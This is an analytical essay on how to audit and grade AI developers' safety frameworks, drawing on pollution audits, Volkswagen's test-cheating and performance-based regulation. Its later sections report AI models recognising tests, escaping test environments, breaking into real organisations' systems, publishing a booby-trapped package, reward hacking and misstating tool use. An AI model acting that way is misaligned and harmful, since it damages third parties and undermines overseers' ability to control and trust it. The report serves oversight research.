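The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the backchecks did not, so Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings. The backchecks would have clustered there too if plants had been cleaning up only as much as the law demanded, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. A result just under the limit was easy to invent and less likely to attract attention than a violation.

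Across all the pollutants studied, ordinary audits falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. The firms therefore behaved differently because their incentives had changed, not because honest auditors had replaced dishonest ones.

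The last row of the table suggests that the reform didn't end false reporting. The experiment also can't show which of the reform's four parts mattered most, since treated plants got all four together. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But that comparison is between years, so something else could have changed at the same time.

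3ie, an organisation that supports research on development programmes, reports that the Gujarat regulator changed its audit system in January 2015 because of the study. The new guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This is still unusual. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of when they wrote, the audited firm hired its own auditor.

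Gujarat's auditors measured results rather than judging procedures. A rubric that replaced procedural criteria with test results would have the same problem if developers chose and paid the testers. The problem might be worse, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models and there are few developers to hire them. An evaluator that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

Regulators could copy most of the Gujarat reform for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the evaluators, and another team could rerun a random share of their tests without warning.

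### What a pass is worth

An audit is informative only if firms with ineffective controls fail it more often than firms with effective ones. Suppose 50 out of 100 firms have effective controls, and 90% of those firms pass an audit, as do 60% of the other 50. Then 75 firms pass, 45 with effective controls and 30 without. A pass therefore raises the probability that a firm has effective controls from 50% to 60%.

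Suppose a stricter auditor passes only 20% of the firms with poor controls. Then 10 of those firms pass, so 45 of the 55 firms that pass, or 82%, have effective controls.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(effective, given a pass) = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of firms with effective controls before the audit, t is the share of those firms that pass, and f is the share of the other firms that pass. If t and f are equal, the result is b, so a pass is no evidence that a firm's controls are effective.

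Wrongly passing a firm usually matters more than wrongly failing one. If the lenient auditor passed every firm with effective controls instead of 90%, a pass would still mean only a 62.5% chance of effective controls. The share of firms that have effective controls also matters. If it were only 10%, even a pass from the strict auditor would mean just a 33% chance of effective controls.

In the Gujarat data, 41% of particulate readings under ordinary audits were truly within the limit, but auditors reported 93% as within it. Even if auditors passed every reading that was within the limit, only 44% of their passes (41 out of 93) were correct. A pass would therefore have raised a regulator's confidence that a reading was within the limit from 41% to 44% at most.

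| Audit | Probability before the audit | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, lenient | 50% | 60% |
| Hypothetical, strict | 50% | 82% |
| Gujarat, ordinary audits, particulates | 41% | 44% at most |
| Gujarat, ordinary audits, all pollutants | 56% | 66% at most |
| Gujarat, reformed audits, all pollutants | 62% | 92% at most |

The hypothetical rows are about effective controls, and the Gujarat rows are about readings within the legal limit. The Gujarat figures are maximums because they assume auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. This is reasonable for ordinary audits, which rarely reported a violation. Under the reformed system, false passes and false failures may have partly cancelled out, so the true figure could be well below 92%. Pollution can also change in the days between an audit and a backcheck. The improvement is still large, and it came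 from changing the auditors' incentives, since the reform did not change the legal limits or the measuring methods.

Nobody has good estimates of t and f for AI safety frameworks. If a grader reads only documents, f could be high, because a developer with weak safeguards can still describe a thorough process. A second good grade may also add little evidence. The Future of Life Institute's panel drew on SaferAI's evidence, so if one group overrated a framework, the other could easily do the same.

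### Penalties depend on accurate reports

The plants in Gujarat's reformed system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

Several very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

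The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the most polluting plants, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator used its powers. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of the regulator's actions when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

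Accurate audits would affect only the worst plants. For example, suppose cleaning up costs a plant $2,000 and a shutdown costs it $20,000. The regulator shuts down 70% of the extreme polluters that auditors report, but only 5% of the mild ones.

| | Auditor reports 10% of violations | Auditor reports every violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, extreme polluter | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| Expected penalty, mild polluter | $100 | $1,000 |

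The extreme polluter has a financial reason to clean up only if the auditor is honest. The mild polluter would rather risk the penalty even then.

Gujarat's regulator was already willing to punish plants, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the study. Its power to punish had less effect while auditors hid violations, and honest reports made little difference to mild polluters, who rarely faced the harshest penalties. A law on AI safety frameworks would also need both honest audits and serious penalties. If independent auditors caught a large developer breaking its framework and the fine was less than a day's revenue, the developer would have about as little reason to change as the mild polluters did.

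Firms can also avoid the audit. About 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under ordinary audits, especially dirty plants were less likely to submit one. A grader who leaves out firms with no audit, or no framework, may therefore miss some of the worst.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from less pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what plants spent on cutting pollution includes only equipment. The experiment also lasted just two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check them.

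### Comparing the styles of rule

The Gujarat study tested a better way to audit plants under a pollution limit. It didn't test whether a limit works better than a duty to plan, and evidence on that sort of question is thin. In 2018 the National Academies found that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of each type of rule were too often anecdotal, and that there was a lack of systematic research on which types work, for which problems and under which conditions.

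Some good studies have appeared since then, but their questions are narrower. Neither of the 2024 studies of certified safety management, one American and one Danish, compared a management system with a list of required safeguards or a limit on injuries. Researchers studying corporate social responsibility have been working on a more basic problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers need to move from asking whether companies carry out their social responsibility activities to asking how those activities affect the environment and society.

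A proper comparison would apply different types of rule to similar firms facing the same hazard. But governments usually change the rules for a whole industry at once, and often change several together, as the US did when it introduced HACCP alongside limits on Salmonella. A regulator that oversees hundreds of plants could randomly assign half of them to write a plan and the other half to meet a limit, then measure the same harm in both groups without warning them. Gujarat's regulator has already shown that a government can randomise how it enforces its rules.

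## Could a rubric grade results instead?

No experiments compare the styles of rule directly, so the case for grading results rests mostly on argument, but the argument is good. A performance-based rule regulates the outcome the public cares about. If a law limits the pollution from a car's exhaust, the maker can adjust the fuel mixture, change the engine, build a lighter car or add a filter, and will probably choose whatever costs least. The limit also applies to engines invented after officials wrote it.

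*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies discussed these advantages. Some participants suspected that prescriptive rules can act as a "fig leaf", because a regulator may require a technology without knowing how much safety it provides. Debating a performance target at least makes people consider how much safety they want.

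A rubric that graded AI developers on results would have the same appeal as performance-based regulation. It would give no credit for a risk committee that changed nothing, and a developer that controlled its risks well would lose no marks for having a short framework.

American presidents of both parties have encouraged agencies to use performance standards, but Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead couldn't find any systematic study comparing the effects of these standards with those of other rules. More than a decade later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still called the reasons for preferring performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural".

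### How a target can go wrong

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's summary of that article in The Regulatory Review, describes four problems. First, businesses and environmental groups still sue over the level of a limit, even when firms can choose how to meet it. Second, firms can use that freedom to evade the rule through fraud and gaming. Third, firms may "teach to the test" by satisfying the measurement in a way that does little for the rule's purpose. Fourth, regulators can have tunnel vision and set a target for one goal without noticing what firms will sacrifice to reach it.

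American rules on medicine bottles focused too narrowly on one result. Regulators required caps that children couldn't open, and manufacturers made caps that many adults couldn't open either. Some frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags had a similar problem because the official crash test used a dummy the size of an average man. The airbags passed the test and protected many people, but they killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

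Regulators eventually fixed both problems by having adults open the bottles too and by using dummies of several sizes. A rubric for AI would need equally careful tests. If it graded a filter only on the share of dangerous requests blocked, a developer could get full marks by refusing every question about biology, including those from doctors.

Coglianese accepts that any type of rule can have these problems, but thinks performance standards make some of them more likely by focusing attention on a narrow goal.

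### Volkswagen's two engines in one

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while breaking the limit on the road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. When they realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, they decided to cheat the test with software.

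Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence and switched the car to a mode that met the emissions limit. In normal driving, the software greatly reduced the emissions controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. In 2014 the engineers improved the software's test detection by having it check the steering wheel's angle, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with cheating software in the United States.

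The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, exposed the difference by commissioning West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. The researchers tested just two Volkswagens, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). They published their results in March 2014, and Volkswagen staff then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months. The EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for this kind of software, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

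EPA had faced the same problem in the 1990s. Heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their onboard computers switched to settings that increased power, fuel economy and pollution. EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million but denied that their software was illegal. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

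Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules can only be as effective as the tests behind them. Volkswagen's case supports this, but it also shows an advantage of rules about measurable results. Outsiders needed only two cars and some portable equipment to contradict years of official tests. Volkswagen's settlement with EPA requires the company to test its cars in use with the same type of equipment. An outsider who doubted a chemical plant's safety plan would have no equally quick way to check it.

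### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1991 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code, partly to encourage cheaper and more innovative construction. Many builders adopted a Mediterranean style with smooth, continuous cladding. They also started using untreated timber for the frames, and many walls had no cavity behind the cladding to drain water. In New Zealand's wet climate, rain leaked in and the frames rotted.

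*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates that the problem affected between 22,000 and 89,000 homes and created liabilities of NZ$11.3 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen explain that the industry made these changes gradually and for separate reasons, and didn't foresee that together they would remove a conventional house's defences against damp.

Volkswagen cheated on a precise test, but New Zealand often had no good way to test whether a new building design met the code. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes the weaknesses. The code gave little detail about keeping out moisture, and the law didn't specify any inspections during construction. Local officials couldn't judge the new cladding. Private certifiers could also approve buildings, and local authorities had to accept their certificates, even though many certifiers were poorly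 trained. Developers could choose a lenient area to build in, then choose between the local authority and a private certifier. This led to a race to the bottom, and the same conflict of interest that affected Gujarat's pollution auditors contributed to it.

The damage also took years to appear. When a builder finished a house, an inspector could only predict whether the walls would stay dry. By the time the frames had rotted, many of the responsible builders and architects had closed their companies, so local authorities paid most of the cost and the government subsidised repairs. Punishing bad results works only if the responsible firm still exists and can afford to pay, and an AI catastrophe could easily cost more than the developer is worth.

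May doesn't think performance-based regulation caused the crisis by itself. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes, and Vancouver banned the method until Canada updated its code. May expects that some buildings would also have leaked under New Zealand's old rules, but that officials would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. New Zealand's official reviews came to a similar view and supported keeping a performance-based code. According to Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), the replacement system in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative.

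Zuccollo and Hensen question whether the 1991 reform made the country worse off. They cite a calculation by the economist Brent Layton that puts the cost at about $1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the reform would have offset. The calculation doesn't show that the reform produced such a gain. Zuccollo and Hensen also argue that a law can't last, even if it benefits the country overall, unless it has a way to avoid or handle large losses that fall on a limited group of people.

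### Why a clean record proves little

New Zealand's leaks eventually became visible, and there were thousands to count. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead point out that when disasters are rare, regulators can't measure performance directly and have to predict it.

The rule of thumb that n years without an event rule out only rates above about 3/n a year comes from a short calculation. Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that each year at each developer is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n developer-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

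(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians say the record rules out higher values with 95% confidence.

Three clean years at ten developers therefore rule out only risks above roughly 10% per developer each year. Ruling out an annual risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean developer-years, or 300 years at ten developers. The problem is worse for a rubric because it grades each developer separately, and three clean years at one developer rule out only an annual risk above 63%.

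The next table shows how likely a clean record is at different levels of risk.

| True annual risk per developer | Chance that ten developers have no catastrophe in three years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

A developer is likely to have a clean record whether its annual risk of causing a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, so the record hardly helps a grader tell the two apart. The difference matters a great deal, because if all ten developers had a risk of 1%, the chance of a catastrophe each year would be almost one in ten.

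The calculation also makes the record look more informative than it is. Developers use similar methods and may overlook the same dangers, so their years aren't really independent. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant as models become more capable. If it doubled every year, three clean years at ten developers would be compatible with a risk of about 4% per developer in the first year, 8% in the second and 16% in the third. The risk in the fourth year, which is what a regulator needs to know, could then be 32%.

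### What AI tests stand in for

A rubric that graded results would therefore have to grade what developers or outsiders can measure before a catastrophe. The main candidates are tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and quantitative risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm.

| Measure | What someone measures or estimates | What it stands in for | What it leaves out |
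|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether a model can do a harmful or closely related task | How much the model could help someone cause harm | Who would try, and what would stop them |
| Safeguard test | How often attempts to misuse the model succeed | How well the safeguards would resist real attackers | New kinds of attack, and the harm each success would cause |
| Quantitative risk threshold | The probability and size of future harm | The harm itself | Anything the estimate's assumptions miss |

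Like a list of the chemicals stored at a plant, a capability test shows the potential for harm but not the chance of an accident. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead point out that a regulator has to know how a proxy relates to the harm in order to set the best limit on it. For exhaust fumes, the regulator has to know how emissions affect health. If an AI model's score on a biology test rises from 40% to 80%, the risk of an attack might double, rise tenfold or barely change, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

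Safeguard tests are closer to a normal performance standard because they measure whether a control works, as a Salmonella test does after a chicken plant's acid bath. By the same 3/n rule, if testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all fail, they can rule out a success rate above about 1% for attempts of that kind.

But a 1% success rate may not be low enough, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also invent methods that the testers didn't try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have got past models' safety training simply by rewording harmful requests. A high score against last year's attacks could give a developer the same false confidence that BP got from its falling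 injury rate.

A quantitative risk threshold is the only one of the measures that addresses adequacy, because it says how much risk is acceptable. The difficulty is showing that a model meets it. Suppose a developer promises to keep the chance of contributing to a biological attack below 1% a year. It expects 100 serious attempts at misuse, its tests suggest that 5% would get past the safeguards, and it assumes that 1 in 1,000 of those would lead to an attack. Its estimate is:

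100 × 5% × 0.1% = 0.5% a year

The developer meets its threshold. But if 1 in 100 of the successful attempts led to an attack, the result would be 5%, far above the threshold. Tests can provide evidence for the 5% bypass rate, but the other two numbers are mostly judgement.

At the 2002 workshop, one participant worried that rules based on predictions would encourage "legitimate self-delusion", with firms sincerely choosing the assumptions and data that made their plans look safe. Others defended numerical risk estimates because officials have to decide under uncertainty anyway, and a formal estimate makes them do so systematically. Both points apply to AI. A published estimate would be weak evidence that a model was safe, but it would let outsiders see which assumption the conclusion depended on.

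People are also reluctant to name an acceptable number of deaths. In a survey reported by May, only 20% of American officials who help write building codes were comfortable giving a figure for acceptable loss of life. AI developers seem to share this reluctance, since none of the frameworks that SaferAI scored included a full figure.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

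Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured part of this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tried to predict how often new models would misbehave once people were using them. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted various kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers made the same measurements on its real conversations and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

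They compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For types of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common 92% of the time. The older test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covered only a few releases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a grader who used the older test to decide which of two models would produce less banned content could easily have chosen the wrong one.

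Predicting how often a model would misbehave was harder. Most of the simulation's estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, some of which engineers could fix.

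The simulation also did no better overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed, which made this assumption hard to beat. Of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

Outside graders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Using public data would make graders somewhat less dependent on a company that otherwise chooses the data, runs the tests and reports the results.

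These results are encouraging for grading common misbehaviour, but they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. Old conversations may also fail to reveal dangers from a new model's new abilities. Common misbehaviour may predict catastrophe as poorly as everyday injuries did at chemical plants.

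### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it to, and might then behave differently.

Most of the tests that Williams and colleagues examined were easy to recognise as tests. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of tests and of real conversations, and asked it to tell them apart. It identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. Often the format revealed the test, such as when the questions looked like an exam. The simulated conversations looked much more like real use, which is another reason to prefer them.

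A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal workings so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This gives developers a possible remedy, but an outside grader would need access to the model's internals to use it.

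*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition was measured. Saying that a model "knows when it is being tested" could mean that it can identify a test when asked, that it thinks about being tested unprompted, or that it changes its behaviour as a result. Only a change in behaviour would make the test result wrong.

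The error could also be in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests, points out that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no real consequences. A grader therefore can't correct for this by taking a few marks off every developer's score.

In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A rubric that graded results would have had nothing to grade for that model, while a developer with a less careful evaluator could have received a score.

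## Do AI developers' grades match their safety record?

A grader can compare a framework's grade with what the developer and its models later did. The best comparison would count broken commitments and failed safeguards at every graded company over several years, with equal scrutiny of each. The evidence from 2026 is much patchier, consisting of scattered cases of commitments kept or changed, several escapes from test environments, one set of tests that covers many developers' models, and a few outside reviews of a single company.

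### Grades for plans and grades for practice

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel graded AI developers' practices as well as their plans, most directly in the risk assessment and current harms domains. The current harms domain also covers privacy and military use.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
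| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Every company's grades for frameworks and risk assessment are within one step of each other. Developers with better plans therefore seem to have done more testing, which is some evidence that they follow their plans. But the panel relied on published documents and companies' own answers for both grades, and an expert who admires a company's framework may also grade its testing generously.

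The grades for current harms match companies' frameworks less closely. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but scored better than Meta, which has one. The institute also reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave reassuring public messages that didn't match how their companies acted commercially and politically. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

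The panel saw evidence only up to 3 June 2026, and most of what outsiders now know about failures at these companies came out after that.

### Commitments kept, changed and missed

Developers have clearly acted on some of their commitments. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the model's biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, as readers of its framework would expect. Anthropic promised risk reports with external review, published one in August, and let METR review at least two of its sections.

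A company gives up less by publishing a document than by delaying a product. In late September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows that safety staff could affect a release. It is weaker evidence about the framework, since a company may delay a model for reasons its framework doesn't mention.

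Other commitments changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Even when a threshold is fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that judges for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold could follow its framework carefully and still be wrong about which parts apply.

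Anthropic has also disclosed lapses. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights further admissions from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

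In these lapses, Anthropic fell short of what it intended, but it didn't necessarily breach its framework. Counting only formal breaches would favour developers with vague commitments.

A framework's scope also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released. It covers internally used models only in some cases, and then for the risk that they get around oversight. But the most serious failures of 2026 happened during training and testing.

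### The escapes of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026), a news story in Ukrainian.

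The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

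| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real user data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
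| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

These incidents are strong evidence that Anthropic's containment of outside tests wasn't *effective*. The company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its monitoring had missed tests run by outside partners. The January incident went undetected until August, and the two organisations Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts for more cases and found no others as serious.

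The incidents are weaker evidence about the safeguards on released models. Anthropic had left off its usual cyber filters to measure what the models could do, and its later tests suggested that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

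Anthropic's explanation of its incidents also changed within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

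That revision matters to graders who rely on company reports, because Anthropic was unusually open in July and still gave an account that it later considered too favourable to its models.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

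OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also begun to develop safety cases for training runs. These are specific measures that an outsider could test, but OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face escape, and another model escaped a month later.

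A pause is hard to score because it shows that a company will accept a delay for safety, but also that an earlier safeguard failed. A company that never pauses may have better controls, or it may be less willing to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed less than it seemed. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary and pointed to its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the July incidents and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

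Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best grades for safety frameworks in the summer index, and both had serious incidents in which models escaped from tests. At least two of Anthropic's four incidents had happened by 3 June, but Anthropic didn't yet know about them, so the panel couldn't have considered them. A company could therefore earn a B- for its framework and still fail to keep its models inside a test.

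Companies with lower grades aren't necessarily safer. eWeek reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and other developers may have had escapes they didn't find or publish. Putting every company's models through the same test would allow a fairer comparison.

### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public record of such tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

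Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table combines some of the results, including those reported by InternetUA and Faisal, with the panel's framework grades.

| Model | Developer | Framework grade, summer 2026 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | C+ | 1.1% |
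| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | B- | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | C | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (SpaceXAI) | D | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | C | 62.8% |

The grades match the cheating results fairly well, but the match could be luck. If Astra, Fable, Neon and Grok represent their developers, the ranking by cheating is the same as the ranking by framework grade, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those match the grades at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six.

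The result also depends on which Google model represents the company. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Gemini 4 Neon, Google falls behind xAI, and a match at least as good would occur by chance 38% of the time (in nine of the 24 possible orders).

Google's models show most clearly why a company's grade can't predict how a particular model will behave. Google's C applies both to a model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and to one that cheated in 62.8%. A change of framework could explain part of that gap, because an older edition may have covered Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to an earlier generation. It is much less likely to explain why Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The two came out six days apart in November, so the same edition probably covered both.

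A high cheating rate also would not necessarily violate a framework. Developers set their thresholds at severe harm, and a model can cheat constantly on office tasks without crossing any of them.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and Fable. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% deserves much more weight, because the model must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach it. Cheating also occurs outside Gray Swan's tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

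One experiment by Anthropic suggests a connection between frequent cheating and catastrophic risk, though such cheating needn't be a sign of that risk. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it knew models could cheat. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model didn't misbehave as much before this training.

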